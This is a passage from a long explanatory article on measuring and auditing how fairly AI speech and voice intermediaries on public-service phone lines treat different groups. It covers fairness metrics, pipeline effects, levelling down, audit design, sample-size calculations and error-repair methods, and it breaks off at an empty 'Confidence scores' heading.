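An office has to decide what to measure before it can tell whether its bot treats one group worse than another. The usual fairness measure for a speech recogniser is the gap in word error rate (WER) between groups. That gap covers only one step, and it can be a poor guide to the service people get at the end.

Suppose a phone line for reporting wages has a word error rate (WER) of 10 percent for two groups, but group A's errors fall mostly on words like "um" and "the". The speech recogniser might then get the wage wrong in 2 percent of group A's calls and 12 percent of group B's, six times as often, despite the equal WERs. Conversely, if the WER is 10 percent for one group and 20 percent for the other, but everyone types the amount on the keypad, both groups may get the right payment equally often.

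### Equal opportunity for a whole pipeline

A comparison of final outcomes has to allow for the fact that some people don't qualify for what they ask for. Equal opportunity, a measure that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed in 2016, does this by looking only at people who are entitled to succeed. It requires the same success rate in every group:

P(success | entitled, group A) = P(success | entitled, group B)

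Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a benefit, and 600 in group A and 300 in group B are entitled to it. The office approves 540 of the entitled people in group A, 270 of those in group B, and nobody else. It fails a test called demographic parity, which compares approval rates regardless of entitlement, because it approves 54 percent of applicants in group A and only 27 percent in group B. But it meets the standard of equal opportunity, because it approves 90 percent of the entitled people in each group. If it approved only 240 of the entitled people in group B, or 80 percent, it would fail equal opportunity too.

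Equal opportunity doesn't cover people who aren't entitled. A stricter measure, equalised odds, also requires the same rate of mistaken approvals in each group, which matters if people later have to pay the money back.

The success rate of a whole pipeline has to be the share of people who get correct service, out of everyone who tries to make a request. An office that counts only completed applications leaves out the callers who never got past the identity check.

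The office also has to know who was entitled, and its own decisions are a bad source for that. If it refused a woman because of a mistranslation, its records list her as not entitled, and she drops out of the calculation. An office could wrongly refuse half of group B and still score perfectly. Lin and colleagues give the same warning about testing speech software against biased labels.

### Error and exposure in one formula

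A group's rate of correct service depends on how often the front end makes mistakes with the group's members and how often they have to use it. Let x be the group's exposure and e the share of its machine-handled requests that get a wrong record. Let a be the chance of correct service after a correct record, b the chance after a wrong one, and h the chance when a person handles the request.

Of the requests that the machine handles, a share 1 − e have a right record, and a fraction a of those end in correct service. The remaining share e have a wrong record, but a fraction b of those still end well, because somebody catches the mistake or it makes no difference to the decision. Weighting this by exposure and adding the requests that people handle gives:

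correct service = x[(1 − e)a + eb] + (1 − x)h

Take invented values of a = 0.95, b = 0.45 and h = 0.93 for two groups that differ in exposure and error:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (x) | 40% | 80% |
| Front-end error (e) | 10% | 20% |
| Correct service from the machine | 90% | 85% |
| Correct service from a person | 93% | 93% |
| Correct service overall | 91.8% | 86.6% |

We can split the 5.2-point gap by changing group 1's error rate and exposure one at a time. Raising its error rate to 20 percent, with exposure still at 40 percent, lowers its correct service by 2.0 points. Then raising its exposure to 80 percent lowers correct service by another 3.2 points. By this calculation, exposure accounts for most of the gap.

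If exposure is counted first instead, it accounts for only 1.2 points and error for 4.0, because errors do more damage when more requests go through the machine. Error alone adds 2.0 points, exposure alone adds 1.2, and the combination adds another 2.0. The software's supplier and a critic could therefore truthfully give different figures for the effect of error, 2.0 and 4.0 points respectively.

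An office that wants to help group 2 can avoid the argument by starting from the group's current error rate and exposure. Halving the error rate would add 4.0 points to the group's rate of correct service, and halving the exposure would add 3.2 points.

With these values, the machine does as well as a person at an error rate of 4 percent, and below that, sending more people to it would improve service, so exposure isn't harmful in itself. The damage also depends on what happens after a mistake. If better checking raised b from 0.45 to 0.75, the gap would shrink to 1.6 points with the same recogniser and exposure.

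The formula's result is only as accurate as its five inputs, and real groups may differ in all of them. Somebody who can't read the receipt is less likely to catch a wrong record, so b may be lower for people with limited English. Offices also tend to give machines the easy requests. In that case, the machine's 90 percent and the staff's 93 percent come from different kinds of requests, so moving a request from one to the other may not change its chances as the formula predicts.

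### When every step has to succeed

In some pipelines a failure at any step ends the request. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out what happens to equal opportunity in this case. Their main example is a company that chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. For each group:

P(hired | qualified) = P(interviewed | qualified) × P(hired | interviewed and qualified)

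Dividing the minority's version of this equation by the majority's shows that the ratios for the individual stages multiply. If qualified minority candidates get interviews 90 percent as often as qualified majority candidates, and those interviewed get jobs 90 percent as often as their majority counterparts, the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A third stage with the same ratio would lower it to about 0.73.

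US hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 as a warning sign. Three suppliers that each run one stage could all report an acceptable ratio of 0.9, even though the combined ratio across the three stages is about 0.73.

Multiplying the ratios works only if nobody can skip a stage, the first ratio covers everyone qualified for the job, and the second covers the qualified people who got an interview. Bower and colleagues call the assumption about the first ratio "a bit troublesome", because whoever picks the interviewees may judge only their CVs, and someone who would do the job well may have had no help writing one.

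An identity check can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it lets through 95 percent of callers whose name matches the file, in both groups, and nobody else. Among callers whose names match, it treats the two groups equally. But if the name matches for 98 percent of entitled callers in group A and only 80 percent in group B, perhaps because the database stores some names in a different order, the check lets through 93 percent of group A's entitled callers and 76 percent of group B's. The multiplication should use the ratio of these last two rates, 0.82.

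A later stage can sometimes make up for an earlier one. Bower and colleagues imagine 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, all equally likely to be qualified, competing for 20 interviews and two jobs. Treating everyone alike gives an average of 0.2 minority hires. Tripling the minority's relative chance of an interview raises that to 0.5, and so does tripling their relative chance of a job after the interview. But the company can't hire two minority applicants if it interviewed only one. Similarly, a benefits office can't make up for a failed identity check by treating the caller's claim more generously, because it never receives the claim.

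### Fair steps, unfair whole

Equal opportunity compares groups. Individual fairness compares people, and requires that similar people get similar treatment. For two people u and v, with chances p(u) and p(v) of a good outcome:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

D measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two differ in ways that matter to the decision. If D is 0, they must have the same chance.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, prove that two steps can each pass this test and still produce an arbitrarily unfair result. To apply their proof to a benefits office, suppose the office has one batch of disputed records in English and one in Spanish, has time to review only one, and tosses a coin to choose. Everyone has a 50 percent chance of a review. The reviewers then treat everyone within a batch alike, but none of them reads Spanish. They correct every record if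 the English batch is chosen and none if the Spanish batch is chosen. Each English speaker therefore has a 50 percent chance of a correction, and each Spanish speaker has no chance.

An auditor finds equal chances in the coin toss and equal treatment within each batch. The unfairness shows up only when the auditor compares people from different batches after both steps.

It doesn't take bad intentions. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that puts its most talented minority employees on the same team so that they can support one another. If each team then divides a fixed bonus pool according to ability, these employees compete with one another while equally talented colleagues elsewhere have no rivals. The paper's invented figures for four people on two teams show how much this can matter:

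| Person | Ability | Average ability of the team | Share of a fixed pool | Equal bonus based on team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 35 | 60 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 0.6 | 25 | 60 |
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 57 | 40 |
| George | 0.6 | 0.4 | 36 | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally able, but Frank gets far more than Alice from a fixed pool and far less under equal bonuses. George gets more from the pool than Bob, who is better at the job. Giving every team the same average ability wouldn't solve the problem either, because a company could still pair each minority employee with a slightly stronger colleague who always gets the promotion.

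The problem goes away if the later step evaluates each case separately, rather than ranking applicants against each other as some models do. The rule that sets an SSI payment, for example, uses the person's wage regardless of who else reported one that day.

Individual fairness also needs a sensible D. According to Lin and colleagues, some speech researchers measure similarity with a model's numerical representation of the recordings. This is risky for a phone line because two callers who report the same wage in different accents could count as dissimilar, and the definition would then permit the office to treat them differently. D should depend on what people are asking for and on the facts of their case.

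Software pipelines show similar effects in experiments. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested chains of language models in which some models had biased instructions. The models' separate behaviour did not explain the resulting shifts in the final decisions. The tests used only two datasets and covered only gender bias, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

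### Looking only at the end

Final outcomes can also mislead. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send employers a shortlist. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

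An audit that compared only total hires would have missed clear gaps between women and men in shortlisting. For full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0 percent of the women and 11.9 percent of the men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, the rates were 12.1 percent for women and 11.7 percent for men. Women also had a lower rate than men for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 (7.4 against 9.5 percent), but not for the lowest-paid jobs.

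The agency had no data on qualifications, so these figures don't measure equal opportunity, and they can't show whether the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates caused the gaps. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, an auditing company that stands to gain from broader audits. Whatever the cause, a total can look equal because one group does worse on the valuable requests and slightly better on the others. A benefits office could miss such a gap if it counted address changes and disability claims together.

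*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that anyone looking for bias has to examine the whole system, including its staff and procedures. Reducing bias doesn't always require changing the whole system, however. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examined software that searches for documents and then writes an answer, and reduced its unfairness by changing only the part that orders the search results. The same paper points out that no later part can recover a document that the initial search leaves out. An office may therefore be able to fix an unfair pipeline at one step, if that step comes before people have dropped out.

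### What to count

Each of the obvious measures leaves something out:

| Measure, by group | What it misses |
|---|---|
| WER | Which words are wrong, and everything after the transcript |
| Errors on decisive words, such as amounts and "not" | Mistakes that somebody corrects later, and exposure |
| Task completion rate | Waiting time, and people who never got as far as starting a task |
| Silent-error rate | People who gave up, and mistakes that took five calls to correct |
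| Time to correct service | People who never got it, unless the office counts them separately |
| Result for the worst-served group | How many other groups do almost as badly |

A less obvious weakness of WER is that testers need a correct transcript to compare with. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) had three people separately transcribe recordings from Amazon's voice assistant. All three disagreed on 26.2 percent of recordings from postal areas where the software did badly, compared with 16.9 percent elsewhere. Some of the measured WER gap may therefore come from human transcription errors.

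The average time people wait for a correct outcome can mislead when it leaves out those who never get one. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups are owed a payment. In group A, all of them get the right amount after an average of ten days. In group B, 60 get it after an average of eight days and 40 never do. The average makes group B look better off. Counting how many people in each group got the right amount within two weeks avoids this mistake.

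Officials also like a single number for the difference between groups. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* divides the highest group word error rate by the lowest, a ratio that is 2 both for rates of 1 and 2 percent and for rates of 30 and 60 percent. Lin and colleagues list other measures, including the largest gap, the average distance from the mean and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality.

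Suppose two offices each serve four groups. The first gives correct service to 92 percent of people in three groups and 60 percent in the fourth. The second gives it to 92 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other three. Both have a largest gap of 32 points, an average distance of 12 points from the mean and a worst group at 60 percent. The Gini coefficient is 0.07 for the first office and only slightly higher, 0.09, for the second. Publishing all four rates would make the difference clear.

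For a benefits office, the best main measure is probably the share of entitled people in each group who get correct service within a set time of their first attempt. It includes people who gave up, and it covers the bot and the staff together. It doesn't show which step failed, so the office would still need error rates for each step. Each group also needs enough cases to rule out chance as the reason for a difference.

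### Making everyone equally badly off

An office can close a gap between two groups by making service worse for both. In the example with two groups, suppose the office cuts staff training, and the share of requests that staff handle correctly falls from 93 to 80 percent. Group 1 loses more because it relies more on staff. Both groups now get correct service 84.0 percent of the time, which is less than either group got before.

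Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine software that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers can change borderline predictions for Black patients from low to high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by changing some white patients' predictions from high to low risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this last step levelling down. It makes the numbers equal, but misses more cancers in white patients and finds no more in Black patients.

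Fairness software can lower results for the better-off group because developers usually set it to find the most accurate solution that makes the groups equal. Changing decisions on uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group's results to match the other's. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, both reached parity partly by lowering results for the better-off group. The toolkits' usual reports give only the difference between groups, so they don't show this loss.

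A shrinking gap therefore doesn't always mean that the worse-off group is doing better. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but the rates themselves fell from about 18 to about 9 percent. Galdón-Clavell thinks more people may have been competing for each vacancy. At Amazon, Dheram and colleagues cut the relative gap in word error rate between the worst-served areas and the rest from 56.3 to 38.5 percent. Errors fell by 10 percent in the worst-served areas and rose by 1.6 percent elsewhere. Without that rise, the gap would still have fallen to about 41 percent, so most of the narrowing came from fewer errors in the worst-served areas.

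Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gaps between groups as a warning that something may be wrong, but they object to making equality the target and propose a minimum standard for every group instead. With a minimum of 90 percent correct service, group 1 in the original example already passes at 91.8 percent, and making its service worse would not help group 2 pass. The office could raise group 2 from 86.6 percent to the minimum by cutting either the group's front-end error rate from 20 to 11.5 percent or its exposure from 80 to 37.5 percent.

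A minimum has its own weakness, because an office can set it low. With a minimum of 85 percent, both groups pass and nothing changes, so the office should publish both groups' rates even after they pass.

A loss to the better-off group is not levelling down if it helps the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help no one else. Suppose the two groups make the same number of requests, and the office moves staff time from group 1 to group 2, enough to handle 10 percent of either group's requests. Group 1's correct service falls by 0.3 points and group 2's rises by 0.8. Group 2 gains more than group 1 loses because the machine makes more mistakes with group 2's requests, so having a person handle them helps more.

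## How to audit an AI intermediary

A minimum standard for every group helps only if somebody can measure how each group does. Auditors have six main ways of doing this:

| Design | What it can show | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech scored against a reference transcript | How many words a recogniser gets wrong in a group's natural speech | The reference transcript is itself a judgement |
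| Different people saying the same words | Whether pronunciation causes errors | A fixed script leaves out grammar and word choice |
| Synthetic voices that differ only in accent | Whether accent alone changes the result | The software may change more than the accent, or change it too little |
| Simulated callers | How an agent fails, over thousands of calls | They don't behave like real callers |
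| Real people doing set tasks | Whether members of a group get what they ask for | Nothing is at stake, and the instructions shape what people say |
| Records from live use | What happened to real requests | They seldom show what callers wanted, who they were or why they gave up |

A benefits office needs a controlled test to find out whether an accent causes errors, and it needs to study real people or live records to find out whether people with that accent get the right payment.

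### Synthetic voices and simulated callers

Real speakers with different accents also differ in age, pitch and microphone. Synthetic voices are meant to remove those differences, but *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* (2025) reports that software often fails to separate an accent from the speaker's identity or the words spoken. This failure is also hard to detect, because three of the paper's six automatic measures of accent similarity gave real recordings in different accents much the same scores as recordings in the same accent.

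Cloned voices may also have weaker accents than real speakers. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (2026), a paper on voice cloning, suggests this, though only as an after-the-fact explanation for a setting that worked well. If they do, a test that uses synthetic voices will understate the trouble that people with strong accents have.

When an audit uses synthetic speech, the best safeguard is to repeat part of the test with human recordings. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) did this for a test of emotion in speech, and the two sets of results correlated at above 0.9 for every model. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), three people recorded 100 maths questions, and two models responded to the recordings much as they had to a synthetic voice. Neither check covered accents, so an accent audit still needs its own check against human recordings.

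Simulated callers can have more varied voices than the seven in the τ-bench phone tests. *SpokenUS* (2026) builds its callers from recordings of 542 people in four accent groups. But more voices don't make the callers' behaviour more realistic, and tests with simulated users overestimated how well a retail agent served real speakers of African American English (AAE).

### Is a missing "um" an error?

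Suppose a caller says "um I earned um four hundred fifteen dollars" and the recogniser leaves out only the two "ums". Its word error rate (WER) is 25 percent against a verbatim reference, with two deletions in eight words, but zero against a reference that omits fillers. A recogniser that kept the "ums" would have a WER of zero against the verbatim reference and 33 percent against the other, with two insertions in six words.

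Even professional transcribers disagree about what to write down. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews with speakers of African American English. When one human transcript was scored against another, the word error rate (WER) was between 10 and 20 percent. A speech recogniser's WER could change by about 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript was the reference.

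Fillers and repetitions caused the most disagreement, followed by African American English grammar. If a transcriber changes "he a pastor" to "he's a pastor" in the reference transcript, a speech recogniser that correctly transcribes the speaker's words will be marked wrong.

One remedy is to score a speech recogniser against more than one reference transcript. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's recogniser on 16 hours of podcasts. Its word error rate was 11.2 percent against a verbatim transcript, 9.6 percent against a lightly edited one and 5.45 percent when it could match either version at each point. About half of the apparent errors were therefore differences of style. The researchers work at Rev, which sells transcription, and they acknowledge that using Rev's own transcripts probably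 favoured its software.

### The aphasia audit

Differences in transcription style matter more when one group hesitates and repeats itself more than another. At FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Mei and colleagues presented an audit of six speech recognisers using speech from people with aphasia. They criticised earlier audits for using a single version of the transcript, comparing only broad groups and reporting only word error rate (WER).

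The researchers scored every recording against five versions of the transcript, from verbatim to one without fillers, word fragments or repetitions. They also asked people with aphasia which version they preferred. All six who answered chose the cleanest, because it best reflected what they had meant to say. Six people from one Boston group can't represent everyone with aphasia, but the cleanest version suits a benefits office, which needs the words the speaker intended.

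The choice of transcript changed the results a great deal:

| Service | Verbatim WER, aphasia | Verbatim WER, control | Gap | Cleaned WER, aphasia | Cleaned WER, control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 78% | 42% | 36 points | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| Microsoft | 64% | 37% | 27 points | 26% | 15% | 11 points |
| AssemblyAI | 61% | 36% | 25 points | 24% | 13% | 11 points |
| Amazon | 58% | 32% | 26 points | 24% | 12% | 12 points |
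| OpenAI Whisper | 57% | 32% | 25 points | 23% | 10% | 13 points |
| Google | 32% | 18% | 14 points | 21% | 11% | 10 points |

Cleaning moved Rev AI from the worst service for people with aphasia to the best. Most of the improvement came from removing fillers rather than from the later steps. The gaps in error rate between people with aphasia and the control group shrank from 14–36 points to 9–13 points. The ratio hardly changed, however, and people with aphasia still had roughly twice the control group's error rate.

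Splitting the aphasia group by type showed differences between mild and severe cases that a single average would have hidden. The researchers also matched recordings from the aphasia and control groups by the speaker's age, gender, race and education, and by background noise and number of words. When all the words in each group were pooled, matching reduced the gap in WER from 6–9 points to 1–5 points. The paper calls the findings consistent, but they agree in direction much more than in size.

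The smaller gap may be an underestimate. People with aphasia averaged 27 words per recording and the control group 100, so matching by length over-represents people with milder aphasia. The matched set kept 497 of 1,454 recordings from people with anomic aphasia, the mildest type, but only 10 of 97 from people with global aphasia, the most severe. Matching for age makes sense because aphasia doesn't change a person's age. But short answers are often a symptom of aphasia, so matching for length can remove part of the effect the audit is meant to measure.

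Besides WER, the audit used nine other automatic scores and counted cases of invented text. The aphasia group did worse on all nine scores. The researchers also altered 241 recordings in seven ways, such as adding noise or cutting them off early. Whisper invented text in 7.8 percent of the transcripts of the altered and unaltered recordings combined, compared with at least 0.9 percent in the main audit. Stress tests like this can expose a rare fault without thousands of extra recordings.

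Leaving out recordings also affects the result. When a service returned nothing, as Google's did for 113 recordings, Mei and colleagues counted every word as wrong. Dropping those recordings would have hidden the worst failures. But they did drop recordings that had unintelligible words or fewer than four words. In an audit of a phone line, the same exclusions would remove many of the hardest calls and every plain "yes" or "no".

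### Why ten calls from one person are not ten people

If ten people each phone a benefits line 100 times, an auditor has 1,000 calls but only ten voices. If the software can't handle one caller's voice, all 100 of her calls may fail for the same reason. Treating those calls as independent makes the evidence about her group look much stronger than it is.

Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups with the same underlying speech recognition error rate. Each group had 100 speakers and 5,000 utterances, and some speakers were harder to recognise than others. A standard comparison should find a false difference between the groups about 5 percent of the time, but one that ignored which speaker produced each utterance did so 42.6 percent of the time. Mixed-effects Poisson regression found a false difference 5.2 percent of the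 time.

This method treats the number of wrong words in an utterance as a random count with an average of λ, where:

log λ = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + other factors

The Poisson distribution is a standard model for counts, and it allows WERs above 100 percent. The first term makes the expected number of errors proportional to the length of the utterance. The auditor wants to know the group effect. If it is 0.4 higher for group B than for group A, B's error rate is about 1.5 times A's (e^0.4).

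The speaker effect is the same for all of one person's utterances. The model assumes that these effects follow a bell curve around zero, and the curve's width is estimated from the data. If speakers within a group vary a lot, an auditor needs data from more of them to attribute a difference to the group. A "mixed effects" model combines fixed effects, such as the group, with random ones, such as the speaker.

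Including the speaker effect can overturn results that look publishable. A simple comparison showed significantly fewer errors for men than for women on one part of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read speech, and significantly more on another. Each part had 40 speakers or fewer, and neither difference was significant once the speaker effect was included.

"Other factors" are characteristics, such as age or gender, whose effects could be mistaken for the effect of the group. Fair-Speech, the collection behind several results on race, has many more recordings of Black men than of Black women. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier large Whisper model had a WER on Fair-Speech of 7.9 percent for men and 3.9 percent for women. A comparison by race alone therefore partly reflects the difference between men and women.

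An auditor should publish the raw error rates next to the statistical model's estimates, because the two can disagree. One of Meta's speech recognisers had almost the same word error rate on Fair-Speech for native speakers (4.66 percent) and second-language speakers (4.71 percent), yet the model's estimate was 18 percent lower for second-language speakers than for native speakers. A few people with very inaccurate transcripts can raise a group's overall error rate without changing the rate for a typical member.

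For calls that either succeed or fail, auditors can include the same speaker effect in a logistic regression. Seshadri and colleagues used a related method, generalised estimating equations, for their retail experiment, in which each person did four tasks.

### How many calls an audit needs

Suppose a bot completes 85 percent of requests for group A and 80 percent for group B. The number of independent calls needed from each group is:

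n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 calls per group.

That assumes 900 different callers. If each person makes m calls and the outcomes of one person's calls have a correlation of ρ, the auditor has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten calls each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, which brings the total to about 2,500.

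| Calls per person | Calls per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 325 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 50 | 9,800 | 195 |

Beyond about ten calls per person, extra calls hardly reduce the number of people needed. Even with unlimited calls, the audit would need about 180 people per group. A correlation of 0.2 is a plausible starting point, since differences between speakers made up about a sixth of the unexplained variation in WER in the aphasia audit. Completion rates may behave differently, so auditors should check this with a small pilot.

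Few offices can recruit 250 people with aphasia, but an audit can detect larger gaps with far fewer. Detecting a gap between rates of 85 and 65 percent takes about 70 independent calls per group, or roughly 20 people making ten calls each. A small audit that finds no significant gap therefore rules out only a large one.

### Audits of services in use

A search found no published audit comparing how a live public service's AI intermediary treats people with different dialects, languages or disabilities. The closest public-sector example is the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). The auditors made 167 test calls to the tax agency's staff, reviewed 153 recorded calls and put six questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie. Charlie answered two correctly, while other public AI tools answered five. Six questions are too few to estimate accuracy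 reliably, and the audit doesn't break down its accuracy results by group.

The Canadian audit shows how much an audit's design can affect its results. In the auditors' test calls, staff accurately answered only 17 percent of general questions about individual taxes. In the recorded calls, they accurately answered 50 percent of general questions and 93 percent of questions about the caller's own account. The test calls covered only general questions, which make up about a fifth of the calls that staff answer. Test calls to a wage line would also be limited to general questions unless the office sets up test accounts.

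An agency's own checks may not be enough. In a sample of business-tax calls, one agency's evaluators had rated every answer accurate and complete, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada judged only half the answers complete.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, chose to audit Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and collected example questions that Amazon had published. They rewrote these in five other varieties of English, typed them into the live app and compared the answers. These five steps required only the access that any customer has, so outsiders could use them on a public chatbot.

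Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English. When asked "Is this jacket machine washable?" on a jacket's page, Rufus usually answered correctly, but without the "is", it searched for other jackets instead. It failed on 25 of 36 questions without the verb (69 percent), compared with 6 of 108 product questions that kept it (6 percent). The same questions appeared in several versions, so the sample is smaller than it looks, but the difference is large and points to a problem Amazon could fix.

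A rule-based tool rewrote the questions in each dialect, using linguists' descriptions. It left many of the Chicano English questions unchanged, so a good result for that dialect is weak evidence that the chatbot handles it well. Results for AAE text also don't show how well the chatbot serves Black customers, who may write to it quite differently.

Harvey and colleagues chose a tool partly because existing pairs of texts can be misleading. They examined a collection of African American English (AAE) tweets with standard English translations, which Hofmann and colleagues had used to study dialect prejudice. In more than 10 percent of pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation, so some of the apparent prejudice could be a reaction to swearing. Swearing wouldn't explain Törnberg's later results, which came from inserting AAE features into the same self-introductions.

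### A protocol for a benefits line

An office could combine a paid panel of test callers with a random sample of live calls. It can use the panel to compare groups and the live sample to check whether the test resembles real use.

The groups should include speakers of the area's main languages and dialects, people who stutter, people with dysarthria or aphasia, and deaf people who use speech or captions. The office should also split the disability groups by severity. It should choose its main comparisons in advance, because ten independent comparisons at the 5 percent significance level have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm even when there are no real differences.

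The tasks should cover the most common requests and the ones where a mistake does the most harm. On a wage line, they should include amounts that sound alike, names with several spellings, corrections and sentences with "not". Some test callers should ask for things they aren't entitled to, so that the audit also catches mistaken approvals. The instructions should describe a situation and let callers choose their own words. For Fair-Speech, for example, Veliche and colleagues asked people how they would search for a song, because people sound less natural when they read a prompt aloud.

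To find where a request goes wrong, the office needs a log of every step:

| Step | What to log |
|---|---|
| Start of the call | Time, language chosen and any earlier attempts |
| Listening | The audio, and when the software decided that the caller had finished |
| Recognition and translation | The transcript, the translation and the software versions |
| Identity check and extraction | Each field, and the result of each attempt |
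| Confirmation | What the line read back, and what the caller replied |
| Request for a person | When the caller asked, and whether anyone answered |
| Outcome | The stored record, the decision, any later correction and the total time |

The audit data has to include calls that end early. If a panel member meant $415 and the transcript shows $415 but the record shows $450, the error occurred after speech recognition.

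For panel calls, the office can set up test accounts and work out the correct payment beforehand. For live calls, two reviewers should listen to the recording and apply the rules without seeing the machine's version, and a third should settle disagreements. Reviewers of translated calls need to know both languages. If a recording is ambiguous, only the caller can say what she meant, so the office should count those cases separately instead of guessing.

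Most offices don't know their callers' race, dialect or speech disability, and guessing from a name or voice is a poor substitute. If two groups of equal size have error rates that differ by 10 percentage points, and the guessing software puts 20 percent of each group in the wrong one, the measured gap falls to 6 points. The office would also have created a list of sensitive guesses about people who never agreed to it.

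A panel avoids this because its members choose to take part and describe themselves. Fair-Speech is an example to follow. Its 593 speakers were paid, gave consent and reported their own characteristics, and its terms forbid users from building software that predicts those characteristics. A benefits office could keep panel members' details separate from its client files, publish only group totals and delete the details after the audit.

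Volunteers may be more confident on the phone than the people who give up, so the office still has to review its live calls. It can do much of this without labelling callers by group. The log already records the caller's chosen language, repeated attempts, failed identity checks and abandoned calls. If reviewers find that many of the failed checks involve names in an unexpected order, the office can fix the lookup without recording which callers are Korean.

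## Catching errors and handing over to a person

Even an office that audits its software and fixes what it finds will still record some wages wrongly. If a caller says $415 and the line records $450, the office has six main ways to catch the mistake before it changes her payment:

| Method | How it works on a wage line | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | The line repeats the amount, and the caller confirms or corrects it | The caller misses the mistake, or the software mishears the correction |
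| Asking again | The line asks for the amount a second time | The same voice produces the same error |
| Keypad or text | The caller keys in 4, 1, 5 | The caller can't use a keypad or write easily |
| Confidence score | The software passes calls with low scores to staff | A wrong amount gets a high score |
| Staff review | An employee checks the record | The employee has only the faulty transcript to check it against |
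| Request for a person | The caller says "agent" or presses a key | The software misses the request, or nobody answers |

### Why repair can widen a gap

Suppose two groups make 1,000 calls each. The software gets the amount wrong in 5 percent of group A's calls and 15 percent of group B's. Repair catches 80 percent of group A's errors but only 50 percent of group B's.

silent errors = calls × error rate × share of errors missed

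| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 150 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 75 | 1.9 |
| Silent errors | 10 | 75 | 7.5 |

Group B starts with three times as many errors, and each one is 2.5 times as likely to go unnoticed, so the group ends up with 7.5 times as many silent errors. Repair still helps group B, and the absolute gap shrinks from 100 errors to 65. But if repair worked as well for group B as for group A, only 30 of its errors would stay silent.

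These rates are invented, but such a difference is plausible because the recogniser may also mishear group B's corrections, and some callers can't read the receipt.

### Reading facts back

People miss many errors that they hear but don't see. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024), 48 native English speakers recorded short sentences and then listened to a synthetic voice reading the transcripts. They located 49 percent of the errors, but only 2 percent of the words that the recogniser had added. They judged correctly whether a transcript contained an error 80 percent of the time at normal speed, 76 percent when the voice always spoke slowly, and 85 percent when it slowed down only for low-confidence transcripts. The difference between 80 and 85 percent could be chance. A single dollar amount should be easier to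 check than a sentence, but people who know less English would probably miss more errors.

Voice agents are also poor at using the corrections they get. Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, had agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI talk by phone with simulated callers to collect missing facts such as names, codes and addresses. In the three set-ups with published figures, the agents got between 42 and 69 percent of the facts wrong at first. Of the errors they then checked by spelling or read-back, they corrected only 24 to 37 percent. The agents often repeated the mistake or made up a new value.

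Requiring agents to follow a fixed routine of spelling, read-back, correction and confirmation raised success on ordinary calls by 15 to 37 points and added 21 to 28 seconds per call. Without the routine, agents checked more often when words were hard, but not when the caller had the voice they handled worst. Each agent's success rate was 15 to 28 points lower for its worst voice than for its best, though the size of that gap is uncertain because there were only five voices. The simulated callers spelled perfectly and corrected every faulty read-back, which real callers would not.

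When a voice agent reads details back to a caller, the read-back can contain a mistake. In *EVA-Bench*, one agent read a ten-digit number aloud with only nine digits, so a caller might try to correct a record that was right. Typing avoids both mishearing and misreading. A text agent completed all 200 of Ray and Barres's tasks.

### Confidence scores

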